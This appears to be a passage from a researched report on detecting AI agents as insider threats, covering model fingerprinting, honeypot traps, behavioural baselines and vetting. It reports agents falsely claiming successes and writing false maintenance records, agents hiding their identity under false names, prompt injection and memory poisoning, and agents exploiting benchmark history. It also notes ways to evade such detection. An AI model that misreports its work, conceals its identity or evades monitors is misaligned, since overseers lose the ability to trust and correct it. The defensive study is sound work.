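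A language model forges data much less convincingly when it invents the numbers directly. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for 1,000 random numbers from each of 15 distributions. When a model wrote all 1,000 in one answer, the median model passed the statistical test for about one of the 15 distributions, and the best model passed for six. When each number came from a separate request, ten of the 11 models passed for none. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found that models favour particular numbers, such as 7 and 42. A Qwen3 model with its reasoning switched off gave only 42 when it was supposed to choose numbers from 1 to 100 with equal probability.

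These studies didn't test expense claims, and a model might do better on first digits than on dice. *Benford's Curse* (2025) found that a large collection of training text follows Benford's law, and that when models get a calculation wrong, their first wrong digit is skewed even more towards small values. A model's invented claims might therefore contain too many ones, whereas a person's contain too few. The wording of the request also matters. In a study described in Luxembourg School of Business' *Can AI Invent Realistic Data?* (2026), GPT-4o made up city populations, web traffic and company figures. The results were fairly plausible when the researchers only asked for realistic data, but too regular, with too few extreme values, when they specified the mathematical distribution.

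But an agent doesn't have to invent the numbers itself. Zhao and colleagues describe the usual workaround, which is to have the model write code that calls a standard random-number library. A fraudster who asks a model for 200 plausible claims may get suspicious digits, but can avoid this by asking for a program that draws the claims from the right distribution.

In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) fabricated whole clinical datasets with customised versions of GPT, then refined them to remove telltale patterns. Only 14 of 304 statistical tests on the refined datasets detected signs of fabrication. Four of the datasets passed as authentic, but others still had suspicious distributions.

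Some evidence points the other way. *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* reports that machine learning on digit frequencies detected fake tumour samples almost perfectly, even though programs had made the fakes. But the detector learned from labelled fakes, and an auditor rarely has examples of a new forger's work. In *from dummy data to deepfakes*, ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, suggests another option, which is to compare records with data obtained directly from banks and suppliers. For example, a hotel's own records will show whether the employee stayed there, even if the digits in the invented figures look realistic.

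Unlike night logins, this signal doesn't lose value when honest agents do more of the work. An agent that copies amounts from real invoices doesn't change their digits, so the normal pattern stays the same. The test gets weaker only as forgers switch from making up figures themselves to generating them with a program, which they could have done decades ago. Agents make that switch easier for people who can't write even a one-line program.

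### Mistakes that agents make

Agents make different mistakes from human adversaries. They invent facts, repeat steps that have already failed and report successes they haven't had. In GTG-1002, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained logins, but they didn't work.

Pasquini and colleagues had agents attack test servers that required visitors to name the model they were running. Nearly half of the 16,925 names the agents sent were false, belonging to another model or to none. Thirteen of the 15 models gave the name of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a retired model, at least once, probably because such names are common in training data. One agent running Grok 4.6 made 123 attempts under 69 different names and spellings, and gave its real name only once. The agents had no instructions to lie in these runs.

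Another agent, running the model Kimi K3, had to write maintenance records before a server would release its passwords. It wrote that all checks had passed and that engineers had tested the database under load, although the agent had been connected for only about a minute and nothing in the server's record shows such tests. When it requested a second site's passwords, it sent the same text with the site's name changed. A human thief would also write false records, but might put more effort into the second one.

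Copies of an agent can also repeat the same mistake. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had six web agents each work through a fixed list of pages 30 times. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last page in all 30 runs. Kang and colleagues suggest that these agents plan the whole list at the start and then drop the end. Another agent, Browser Use, sometimes filled in a field twice, probably because the page had changed and the agent's reference to the field was out of date.

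Errors like these help to show that an agent is at work, but harmless agents make them too. The errors are more useful to an organisation that runs its own agents, because it can compare an agent's reports with the logs. If an agent reports backing up a database but the logs contain no backup command, the organisation should investigate. The agent may have made a mistake, followed a planted instruction or concealed something, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which.

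### The techniques of 832 banned accounts

Investigators have traditionally treated a wide range of techniques as a sign of a dangerous intruder. Each technique takes time to learn, so an intruder who used many was presumably experienced or well funded. An agent can supply techniques its operator never learned.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, tested how well breadth still tracks risk. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds points for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm.

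The median account used Claude for 16 techniques, which Guru and colleagues think might have suggested a mature operation five years earlier. Yet the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so breadth accounts for roughly 7% of the variation in risk. Technical skill had a similar correlation with risk, 0.28, after the researchers removed skill from the score to avoid counting it twice. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts used and fewer than several low-risk accounts used.

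The kind of technique was more informative. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement (getting from one compromised machine to others) scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of that gap may exist because the scoring method weights such techniques heavily. Guru and colleagues attribute GTG-1002's exceptional score to its harness, which let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack instead of just giving advice.

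The study shows that breadth is a poor way to rank people already caught misusing Claude. It can't show how well breadth separates attackers from everyone else, because it includes no harmless accounts for comparison. A security tester with permission to attack a company's network might well use 30 techniques too. There is also no comparable figure from before AI, so perhaps breadth was never as informative as investigators assumed.

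Victims' counts would differ from Anthropic's in any case. Anthropic could see everything the accounts asked Claude to do, and 69% of the accounts used it to develop tools such as malicious software. That work happens outside the victim's systems, before the victim has anything to log.

### Why copies of a model resemble each other

A human intruder's habits are individual, whereas agents running on the same model share theirs. Every copy of a model contains the same numbers, set during training, so each copy given the same text assigns nearly the same probabilities to the possible next words. Software then picks among those words partly at random, so two copies may write different sentences, but they tend towards the same choices. Copies that share a harness are more alike still because they also have the same instructions and tools.

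Models are bad at picking random numbers, which shows how strong these preferences can be. Gu and colleagues measured the probability that models assigned to each digit when they had to pick one from 0 to 9. OLMo3-7B-Think, a model trained to reason, put 69% on the digit 3, while its base model, which hadn't had that later training, put 13% on it. Coronado-Blázquez (2025) found in *Deterministic or probabilistic?* that the favourites also vary with the model and the language of the request.

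In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a website could recognise a model from such preferences. They had 14 models answer questions on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon through the same harness. A script in each page recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and the time between them, and they trained a classifier to match these records to models.

The average F1 score over all 14 models (macro F1) was between 73% and 79% depending on the task, compared with about 7% for guessing. This is impressive for a script that has no access to the model's text. The paper's headline figure of up to 96% is for Seed-2.0-Lite, the most recognisable model. Average F1 rose from 27% after ten recorded events to 72% after a hundred.

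Timing was the strongest clue, and random delays reduced the classifier's performance until the researchers retrained it on delayed sessions. Changing the harness reduced performance more. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained classifiers on six models in one harness and tested them on the same models in another, the scores fell to between 0.10 and 0.21, about what guessing would achieve. Training on both harnesses raised the scores to between 0.74 and 0.81. The classifiers had apparently learned how each model behaves in a particular harness, and needed examples of each pairing.

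Attackers can use this method too. If the owner of a hostile website recognises which model a visiting agent runs on, they can show the agent planted instructions known to work on that model, and show everyone else an ordinary page.

### Four layers of evidence

Kang and colleagues built MARK, a system that identifies agent products from evidence it collects at four layers whenever an agent visits a website. They tested each layer alone and then all four together, on six agent products and 30 people. Three of the products ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. The tests of the first three layers also included three traditional web crawlers.

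| Layer | Example of the evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Request timing | Gaps between requests for pages | 85.7% |
| Encryption set-up (TLS) | Order in which the browser offers encryption methods | 76.7% |
| HTTP headers | What the browser states about itself and each request | 82.0% |
| Behaviour in the page | Key presses, clicks and mouse movement | 100% |
| All four | | 100% |

Each layer catches something that others miss. Browser Use sent combinations of headers that no real browser would produce in 89% of its requests, so the header layer alone identified it every time. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had almost identical encryption set-ups and headers, so telling them apart reliably required their mouse and keyboard behaviour. The technical layers help early in a visit, when there is little behaviour to analyse. With all layers combined, MARK's F1 score passed 0.6 after three requests.

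Perfect accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because every agent followed the same instructions on the same small website, and the classifier trained on 29 runs of each agent before it was tested on the thirtieth. The human volunteers also all used a laptop belonging to the researchers, which must have made people easier to recognise by their browser details. Kang and colleagues expect accuracy to fall as the products change, but they didn't test new versions of the agents.

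### Making an attacker's agent write

An agent that attacks a server through typed commands may never load a page with a tracking script. Pasquini and colleagues avoided this problem by using honeypots, fake systems that attract intruders. They call theirs shibboleth traps, after the biblical story in which a man's pronunciation of "shibboleth" revealed who he was.

One trap is a server that appears to hold passwords for electricity substations. To connect, an agent has to state which model it runs. To get the passwords, it has to write several short documents, such as a log entry and a risk assessment. Neither requirement looks like an attack on the agent. In a side experiment, agents gave this trap their real model name in 14 of 15 runs. When a planted instruction asked for the name instead, they gave it in none of 30 runs and became suspicious.

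The traps first use the name the agent gives for its model. Because agents give so many wrong names, a rule ignores retired models and obvious placeholders and takes the first plausible name that remains. This was right in 89% of runs. If there is no usable name, a classifier counts sequences of two to five characters in the agent's writing and picks the known model whose samples are most similar. Writing alone identified the right model out of 15 only about half the time, but the two methods together reached 90 to 92% accuracy on the two traps that used both.

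Another trap identifies the harness. It shows the agent passwords in several formats, because some harnesses blank out part of a password before the model reads it. If the agent tries to log in with a shortened password, the way it was shortened helps identify the harness. The trap also keeps one request waiting for 150 seconds to measure the harness's timeout, and checks whether several requests arrive at once or one by one. Rules based on these signs identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs. One of the four, Claude Code, ran only with Claude Opus 5, so its result may partly reflect the model.

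Pasquini and colleagues then told six models to conceal their identity and gave them a false name. The agents used it in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of the stated names fell from 95% to 8%. The writing classifier's accuracy fell only from 81% to 77%. The 77% is still well above its score on all 15 models, probably because this test used fewer models and a single familiar task.

The researchers suggest trusting a stated name only if the defender already has writing samples from that model, and otherwise identifying the model from its writing. This raised accuracy from 8% to 79% when agents concealed their identity. But the false names in the experiment all belonged to models without samples, so the rule would fail if an attacker chose the name of a model in the defender's collection. Attackers could also have a second model rewrite everything the agent sends, which the experiment didn't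 test.

### Unfamiliar models and unknown operators

New models come out constantly, and classifiers are much worse at noticing an unfamiliar model than at recognising a familiar one. Lugoloobi and colleagues left one model at a time out of training and measured how well the classifier could tell the omitted model's visits from those of known models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most models scored above 0.6, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.84 on one task. But Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to recognise when it was included in training, scored below 0.5 on three of the four tasks.

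Unlike the writing classifier, an agent's honest answer about its name can identify a model that the defender has never tested. When Pasquini and colleagues put a few traps on the open internet, one recorded an attack by DeepSeek-V4.1 in DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which they had tested. If that agent had given a false name, the classifier could only have picked the most similar model already in its set. Adding a new model to the classifier takes only a few samples of the model's writing, but someone has to collect them first.

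Even a correct identification of the model is weak evidence of who is behind the attack. Suppose that a fifth of all attackers use a certain model (an invented figure), and that a defender finds it in two break-ins. If one attacker was responsible for both and always uses that model, the second break-in was certain to involve it. If the attackers were unrelated, there was still a one in five chance. The match therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most 5 in favour of a single attacker. By the same calculation, a match on a nickname that one person in a million would choose has a ratio of up to a million.

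A match on both model and harness is somewhat better evidence, and an unusual home-made harness might identify an attacker nearly as well as a nickname. But attackers can switch models between break-ins, which can make one person look like two. To find the person, investigators still need evidence such as payment records, server rentals, the customer account at the model company or logs exposed by mistake.

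Style, like typing, doesn't reveal when an organisation's own agent has been hijacked, but it can help reveal a stolen login. If an agent's account has always shown the marks of one harness and suddenly shows those of another, either somebody has changed the software or somebody else's agent is using the account.

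## Baselines of normal behaviour

UEBA products extend Denning's profiles to every person, machine and program on a network. They can catch an intruder who has a valid password and uses ordinary tools, which signatures of known attacks usually miss. But they rely on an account's past behaviour to predict its future behaviour, and one new sentence in a prompt can give an AI agent a different task.

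### From log entry to alert

Suppose the accountant copies the payroll database one Tuesday evening. A UEBA product first collects the resulting events from several logs, such as a login, a database query and a file transfer. It then matches them to one identity, which is hard because the login record may contain her email address, the database log a short username, and the file server's log only her laptop's address. *CSTS* (Rahman, 2026), a proposal for a common format for security records, observes that developers of detection systems redo this matching for each new environment.

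Next, the software turns the events into features, which are quantities it can compare. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a design that counts, for each hour, an account's actions, the different kinds of action, the refusals it met, the destinations it contacted and the bytes it moved. The design also looks for new or rare behaviour, such as a person using a device or dataset for the first time or working at an hour when she almost never works, or a program contacting a new destination outside the network.

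The software then compares the features with the account's past. If the accountant copies an average of 200 megabytes in an evening, with a standard deviation of 100, and now copies 2,000, she is 18 standard deviations above her average. The software also compares her with her peers, since every accountant may copy the payroll in the last week of the tax year. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) describes a system that makes this peer comparison and keeps separate baselines for users, roles, devices and contexts. The software combines the differences into a score and alerts an analyst if the score passes a threshold.

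Baselines of normal behaviour work only if one actor is behind each account, that actor's habits are fairly stable, its colleagues do comparable work, and there is enough history to establish what is normal.

### One account, several actors

People already share passwords, but usually not all day, whereas an agent working under the accountant's login may produce more events than she does. In the earlier invented example, she opened 20 files an hour with a standard deviation of 5, so an alarm set at four standard deviations sounded above 40. If an agent now accounts for half of the account's active hours and opens 200 files an hour with a standard deviation of 20, the account's average rises to 110. Its standard deviation rises to about 91, mostly because of the gap between her pace and the agent's. The alarm now sounds above roughly 475, so a thief could take 400 files in an hour without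 setting it off.

The security company DTEX warns in its *i³ Threat Advisory* that confusion between users and their agents makes it harder to trace who made a decision. Studying the behaviour more closely may not resolve this. In one test in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), an agent and an ordinary program run the same script with the same pattern of connections. They differ only in the remote service they contact, so a rule that ignores the service has to flag both or neither. The paper's own detector uses the network addresses of a language-model service together with the command shell that the agent starts, which establishes only that an agent is running.

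Giving each agent its own account solves much of this. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft that adapted UEBA to agents and expired in October 2026, goes further by giving every recorded event a cryptographic signature tied to the agent, a sequence number and a digest of the previous event. A forged or missing record then shows up as a break in the chain. A valid signature still can't show whose instructions the agent is following, because a hijacked agent continues to sign its records correctly.

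### New tasks, overnight updates and short lives

A general-purpose agent can sort invoices at ten, test software at eleven and search the customer database at noon, at the request of three different people, whereas an employee may change jobs only every few years. Each change of task looks like a departure from the agent's normal behaviour. If the monitor is trained to treat all of these changes as normal, its baseline becomes so broad that it may not flag a theft.

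An update can also change an agent's behaviour while its prompts stay the same. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested this with an airline's customer-service agent. The researchers imitated a changed agent by generating 150 new runs with some randomness in the model's word choices. A detector that still used the old baseline became less accurate, and recalibrating it on new runs restored its accuracy. A company could recalibrate its detector after each update, but it would need new runs it had good reason to trust. If someone had tampered with the update, the recalibrated detector would treat the resulting behaviour as normal.

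Sharif's design requires a signed record of every update and treats a sudden change in behaviour without one as suspicious. It also keeps two baselines, one for the last 24 hours and one for the last 90 days. If they diverge, someone may be changing the agent's behaviour gradually. These measures help with unauthorised changes, but after an authorised update the 90-day baseline mostly describes the previous version of the agent.

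Many agents don't last 90 days, or even one day. A company may start an agent for a single task and shut it down four minutes later, in which case nearly everything the agent does is something it hasn't done before. Researchers have the same problem with AgentDojo, a common test of planted instructions, because its runs last only three to five tool calls. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) considers that too short for modelling behaviour. It therefore joins runs into longer sessions and creates individual habits artificially, by giving twelve imaginary users different mixtures of email, calendar and file tasks.

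A company can work around the short life of each agent by keeping one baseline for the role, such as "invoice agent, version 12", and adding every copy's activity to it. It helps that copies of a model behave alike, although the same similarity makes attackers hard to tell apart. A thousand four-minute runs may provide a better baseline for the role than a year of records provides for one accountant.

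Peer comparison also becomes unreliable when the agents are copies of one another. Ten accountants are unlikely to start stealing at the same time, but ten copies of an agent might all read the same poisoned document from a supplier, follow its planted instruction and still look normal compared with one another. If the model is misaligned, its copies may share the unwanted aim from the start.

Comparing different models can work better. *Hodoscope* (2026) presents a tool that summarises the actions of several groups of agents, places similar actions near each other on a map and highlights the areas where one group is much denser than another. The researchers used it on Commit0, a programming benchmark, and discovered that agents could recover the correct code from the project's stored history, which had inflated five models' scores. There was no rule against this because nobody had known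 about it. However, the comparison needs several groups of agents doing similar work, which a company with one supplier and one agent doesn't have.

### Narrow agents

Baselines work better for some agents than for people. An invoice agent reads an invoice, looks up the supplier and records a payment, thousands of times a week. Unlike an employee, it doesn't cover for sick colleagues or open files out of curiosity. Suppose it opens an average of 20 files an hour, with a standard deviation of 1. An alarm set four standard deviations above the average would go off above 24 files. A general-purpose assistant might have the same average but a standard deviation of 40, so its alarm would go off above 180. Stealing 100 files in an hour would trigger the invoice agent's alarm but not the assistant's.

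*Skynet* (2026) offers some support for this. It trained a detector on harmless runs in three restricted settings: a simulated household, simple science experiments and a mock shopping site. The detector sorted those runs into 150 typical patterns and scored new runs against them. With a threshold chosen to keep false alarms below 1%, it flagged about 0.89% of harmless runs it hadn't seen before, so the agents' normal work was regular enough for the threshold to hold. The detection results are harder to interpret because the harmful runs came from other public datasets, and the detector could partly have been recognising the change of dataset.

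A narrow baseline seems most promising against hijacking, because the agent behaves normally until it reads the planted instruction. But a careful attacker might change only the bank account number on one payment. The agent would then open the same files and make the same number of calls as usual, and the monitor could notice the change only if it recorded the payee. An agent this predictable may not need a statistical baseline, because its owner can list the few actions it needs and forbid the rest.

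### A thousand false alarms for each theft

Even a good detector can be useless when harm is rare. Suppose one session in 100,000 is harmful. The detector catches 90% of harmful sessions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. On average, 100,000 sessions then produce

1 × 0.9 = 0.9 true alarms

99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

The likelihood ratio is 90/1 = 90, far better than the ratio of 12 in the night-login example. But the odds of harm started at 1 to 99,999, so multiplying them by 90 raises them only to about 1 to 1,111. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, the false alarms take 167 hours, roughly a working week for four people.

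Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector's performance. A perfect detection rate would raise the true alarms in this example from 0.9 to 1 and leave the 1,000 false ones as they were. Cutting the false alarm rate makes far more difference:

| False alarm rate | False alarms per 100,000 sessions | True alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
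|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 0.9 | 8% |
| 0.0003% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 75% |

The lowest two rates come from *Facade*, which describes an insider-threat detector with a false alarm rate below 0.01%, and as low as 0.0003% for single events such as opening a sensitive document. Very low rates are therefore possible in some settings. The table uses 90% detection at every rate, which is generous because a stricter threshold normally misses more attacks. It also counts sessions, but a detector that judges single events makes many decisions per session, so it needs a lower rate for each.

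Agents increase the number of false alarms because they generate so much activity. Sharif estimates that they produce events at ten to a thousand times the rate of human users. If harmless agents raise a company's total from 100,000 sessions a week to a million, a 1% false alarm rate produces 10,000 false alarms a week instead of 1,000, even if thefts don't increase.

One way to reduce false alarms is to examine fewer sessions. Hanley and Montelibano, for example, searched only the mail of departing employees. To detect hijacked agents, a company could start with sessions in which the agent reads text from outsiders and can also reach sensitive data. If these make up 1% of sessions but include all the harmful ones, the detector raises about 11 false alarms for every true one, which is manageable. Narrowing the search this way doesn't help much with a misaligned agent, which needs no outside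 text to prompt it.

Another option is to have AI check the alerts. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) says that existing insider-threat systems produce far more false positives than analysts can review, and proposes agents that read a user's activity and explain why an event looks suspicious. If such a reviewer dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the true ones, 1,000 false and 0.9 true alarms would become 10 false and 0.81 true. To do this, the reviewer would have to make different mistakes from the detector, but an unusual, innocent session may well look suspicious to both.

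Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that escape human control, favoured anomaly detection as the most practical approach. One considered it the best available way to detect new kinds of threats. But the interviews suggest that generic anomaly detection has a mixed record in cybersecurity, and that hand-written signatures of known threats have historically worked better. An advanced AI might also blend in with normal activity.

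### Simulated employees

Baselines for people are also imperfect, so it would be unfair to judge baselines for agents against an ideal. Companies rarely share real logs of insider crime, so most research uses a simulated dataset named after the CERT program at Carnegie Mellon. The CERT dataset, first released in 2013, imitates a large organisation over 500 days. It includes logins, web visits, emails, file transfers, use of removable drives and personality scores for the imaginary staff. It also includes a few simulated insider crimes, such as one in which an employee browses job sites, approaches competitors and takes data away on a thumb drive.

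*The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reviewed 131 studies that trained detectors on the CERT dataset. Nearly half used version 4.2, in which 70 of 1,000 users are insiders, or one in 14. Fewer than a quarter used version 6.2, in which 5 of 4,000 are, or one in 800. Jurišić and Tomičić call this a "performance bubble", because scores from the easier version don't carry over to places where insiders are rare. The studies also divided their data in different ways, which makes it nearly impossible to say which method is best. Few reported how many alerts an analyst would have to read to find one insider.

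*The Metric That Misleads* (Rimal, 2026) shows how much that last omission can hide. Bipin Rimal, then at Coventry University, trained several detectors on version 4.2 without labels showing which days contained crimes. One was an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and treats days as unusual if few splits separate them from the rest. Another was an LSTM autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a week of activity and then reconstructs it, with larger errors when the week is unusual.

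Rimal compared the detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. He also measured how many attack days each detector caught when false alarms were limited to 5% of harmless days.

| Detector | AUC | Attack days caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.799 | 4.4% |
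| LSTM autoencoder | 0.770 | 14.9% |

The isolation forest has the better AUC, but at this threshold it does slightly worse than chance. It caught 4.4% of the attacks, while flagging 5% of days at random would have caught 5%. Its likelihood ratio is 4.4/5 = 0.88, so an alert is weak evidence that there was no attack. The autoencoder's ratio is about 3. AUC can hide this because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that would produce more alerts than an analyst could review.

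Rimal's detectors missed about 85% of attack days. The attacks they caught were conspicuous, with after-hours web browsing almost ten standard deviations above normal, while quieter insiders stayed within their usual range. The strongest single clue was USB use, which may not help much with agents because an agent in a data centre can't physically carry a drive away.

A simulation of this kind may also be too tidy. Help Net Security's *Why a new AI tool could change how we test insider threat* (2025) reports that detectors trained on datasets like CERT often fail on live networks. It describes Chimera, which tries to produce more realistic records by having language-model agents play the employees. A better human benchmark would use people, as MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, did in 2021 when it asked 150 of its employees to find, collect and send out internal information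 on a live corporate network. It gave some a story in which this was ordinary work for a government customer, and others a nearly identical story with a malicious purpose. Because the task was the same, differences in behaviour between the groups are more likely to come from intent.

So baselines for human insiders are not a proven method that AI agents have suddenly broken. The published evidence for them was already weak.

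### Testing an employee detector on agents

In a companion preprint, also from 2026, Rimal asked whether a detector trained on employees would work on agents. He converted employee logs and agent traces (records of an agent's steps) into a shared set of features and tested three kinds of detector across five domains. An isolation forest trained on 329,000 user-days (one employee's activity for one day) kept 97% of its detection power on agent traces. On tests of agents calling tools, it kept 104.8%, meaning it did slightly better than a detector trained on that kind of data.

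These figures are less impressive than they sound. They compare one detector's score with another's, so 97% doesn't mean that the software caught 97% of attacks. If the measure is AUC, which Rimal uses for his other results, the percentage is also inflated, because random guessing scores 0.5 rather than zero. If a detector trained on agents scores 0.80, a detector that retains 97% of that scores 0.776, but guessing would retain 62.5%. AUC was also misleading in Rimal's study of human insiders. The employees were almost certainly simulated, because the preprint reuses the models from that study, which Rimal had trained on CERT.

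The choice of attacks affects test results as much as the choice of employees. Rimal first tested the detectors on synthetic profiles of the main risks to agents listed by the security foundation OWASP. For tool misuse, where an agent uses a permitted tool harmfully, the AUC was about 0.52, barely better than guessing. On 500 traces from a benchmark called ATBench, it was between 0.81 and 0.94. Rimal concluded that the apparent blind spot was an artefact of circular synthetic tests. If a researcher decides in advance how an attack will look in the features, the test mostly measures that decision.

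The ATBench traces are synthetic too, although Rimal calls them real data. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that picks a type of risk and some tools, then outlines a user's task, the steps and the point at which the danger enters. Other programs write the user's request, the tool calls, the tools' responses and the agent's replies. The pipeline often produces a safe and an unsafe version of the same story. Li and colleagues filtered the results, and people checked all 1,000 traces in the current release, which is twice the size of an earlier one. But the tool calls and their results were simulated, so nobody attacked a working agent.

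ATBench is still a better test than Rimal's own profiles, because other people built it without his features in mind. The jump from 0.52 to as much as 0.94 mainly shows how strongly the result depends on who wrote the attacks. The higher figure is also somewhat doubtful, because when Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 whole traces from the larger release, it classified only 73.7% correctly as safe or unsafe. The comparison is rough, since the measures and releases differ, but a simple detector that does very well on such material may be picking up differences in how the generator writes safe and unsafe stories.

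*Rising From the Ashes* reports that detectors trained on one company's employees rarely work at another company, and they probably transfer no more easily to a different kind of actor. Rahman describes a possible cause, that a feature can change its meaning, or even mean the opposite, in a new environment. For example, contacting fifty servers in an hour may be suspicious for an accountant, while an agent that checks servers may be suspicious if it contacts only one. Rimal's result makes it plausible that the same software can process both employee and agent records, but it doesn't justify using an employee's thresholds for an agent.

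### The sequence of tool calls

If employee features transfer poorly to agents, a monitor needs to record something else. *Structural Representations for Cross-Attack Generalization in AI Agent Threat Detection* (Iyer, 2026) compared two sets of features. The first came mostly from keywords, such as phrases typical of planted instructions, but also included some types of tool and argument. The second ignored the words and recorded only the order of steps, such as a user message, an agent's reply, a tool call, its arguments and its result.

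Iyer used 2,500 synthetic traces, half of them malicious, from five simulated organisations. He left one family of attacks out of training at a time and measured the detector's AUC on that family.

| Attack left out of training | Language features | Sequence features | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Prompt injection (planted instructions) | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
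| Data theft | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Tool hijacking | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Uncategorised attacks | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector tended to rank attacks as safer than normal work. Iyer attributes this to the language-based detector having learned to treat familiar text as safe, which led it to misjudge new attacks. A hijacked tool call can come with polite language. Sequence features did much better, except on social engineering, where the attack consists of persuasion. Combining language and sequence features improved results on social engineering but lost much of the gain on data theft and tool hijacking.

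The sequence features worked surprisingly well, given that they don't include the name of the tool. An agent that emails the payroll to the accountant's manager and one that emails it to a thief can produce the same sequence. The detector reached 0.85, so the simulated attacks must have differed from the simulated normal work in length or order. Real attacks may differ in the same way, or the pattern may come from the program that generated the traces. Iyer acknowledges that the results need testing on real traces, and that attackers could split up their tool calls or add harmless ones. His detectors also learned from labelled attacks in data where half the traces were malicious, far more than one in 100,000.

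Features that include tool names can be tied more closely to how an attack works. *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* studies attacks that plant false information in an agent's long-term memory. These attacks succeed only if the agent retrieves that information before it sends an email. A rule that checks only for this order reached an AUC of 0.956, and a classifier using 19 features of the sequence reached 0.990. The rule works only if the agent's memory lookups appear in the logs and the agent rarely looks things up before writing to someone. An assistant that retrieves a colleague's address before each email would trigger the rule every time.

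## Motive, vetting and fear of punishment

A baseline can help only after someone starts to behave differently. Insider-threat programs also try to predict who might do harm and why. They check job applicants for debts and criminal records, ask managers to report employees who seem bitter, and remind everyone that theft leads to dismissal or prison. These measures assume that the person has a life outside work and something to lose.

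### How an employee becomes a threat

In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, Shaw and Sellers (2015) describe a path to insider harm with four elements, which tend to build up in roughly the same order. The path starts with a predisposition, such as a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules, or ties to criminals or a foreign power. Unusual travel can point to such ties. Ana Montes, a US defence analyst who spied for Cuba, spent a year of college in Madrid, where Cuban intelligence may have recruited her.

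Stressors come next, such as a death in the family, money trouble or a bad review at work. Thomas Dolce, an army employee, did most of his spying during the three years his wife was dying of cancer. The strain then shows in concerning behaviour, including lateness, arguments with colleagues and small security violations. The last element is a poor response by the organisation, which may ignore the signs or dismiss the person so harshly that he wants revenge. In one study that Shaw and Sellers cite, dismissed employees committed more than 80% of the sabotage against the information systems of critical infrastructure. Shaw's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for current personnel security* also includes "crime scripts", the steps an insider takes to carry out the act.

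A single stressful experience at work is weak evidence that an employee is a spy, because plenty of honest employees have also had a poor review or an unpleasant boss. In a 2010 study, 92% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they gave secrets to a foreign government. If 60% of honest employees had too (an invented figure), the likelihood ratio would be 92/60, or about 1.5.

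The model relies on signs accumulating. Four independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would multiply the odds of harm by 81. Debt, drinking and bad reviews often occur together, so real signs are not independent and the true figure would be lower. Shaw and Sellers stress that very few employees show all four elements, and that good management can take even those people off the path.

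Fraud examiners use a simpler scheme, the fraud triangle. It grew out of the American criminologist Donald Cressey's interviews with imprisoned embezzlers, which he published in *Other People's Money* (1953). According to the triangle, a trusted employee steals when he is under pressure (usually from a money problem he can't admit to), has an opportunity to take money unnoticed, and has a rationalisation such as "I'm only borrowing it".

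### An insider with no private life

An AI agent has no salary, passport or marriage, so much of what vetting officers look for doesn't exist. In *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), Paul Martin, a former head of the British government's authority on personnel security, and Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute consider what could replace it. They go through the usual checks on applicants, including identity documents, criminal records, work history, debts, suspicious travel and known associates, and conclude that none maps directly onto an AI system. They suggest that the closest equivalent to keeping bad company is a corrupt training dataset. Most of the security measures employers use after hiring do carry over, such as access controls, automated monitoring and the investigation of leads.

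Pistillo and colleagues, in their June 2026 memo for the safety organisation Apollo Research, want the US government to adapt the measures it already uses on staff for AI models. These measures include common guidelines for clearances, continuous vetting, monitoring of classified networks, and early intervention with people heading towards a harmful act. They consider this urgent because models already run on classified networks, and the Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, has more than 1.3 million users. They think AI models may currently pose a greater risk than people, since programs to address insider risk at least exist for people.

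The memo's phrase "functionally indistinguishable" refers to access and potential harm, not to warning signs, so the two positions are closer than the phrase suggests. Pistillo and colleagues propose adversarial testing, continuous monitoring, and controls that limit the damage if those fail. All three have counterparts in Martin and Mercer's list, and neither group proposes credit checks for agents.

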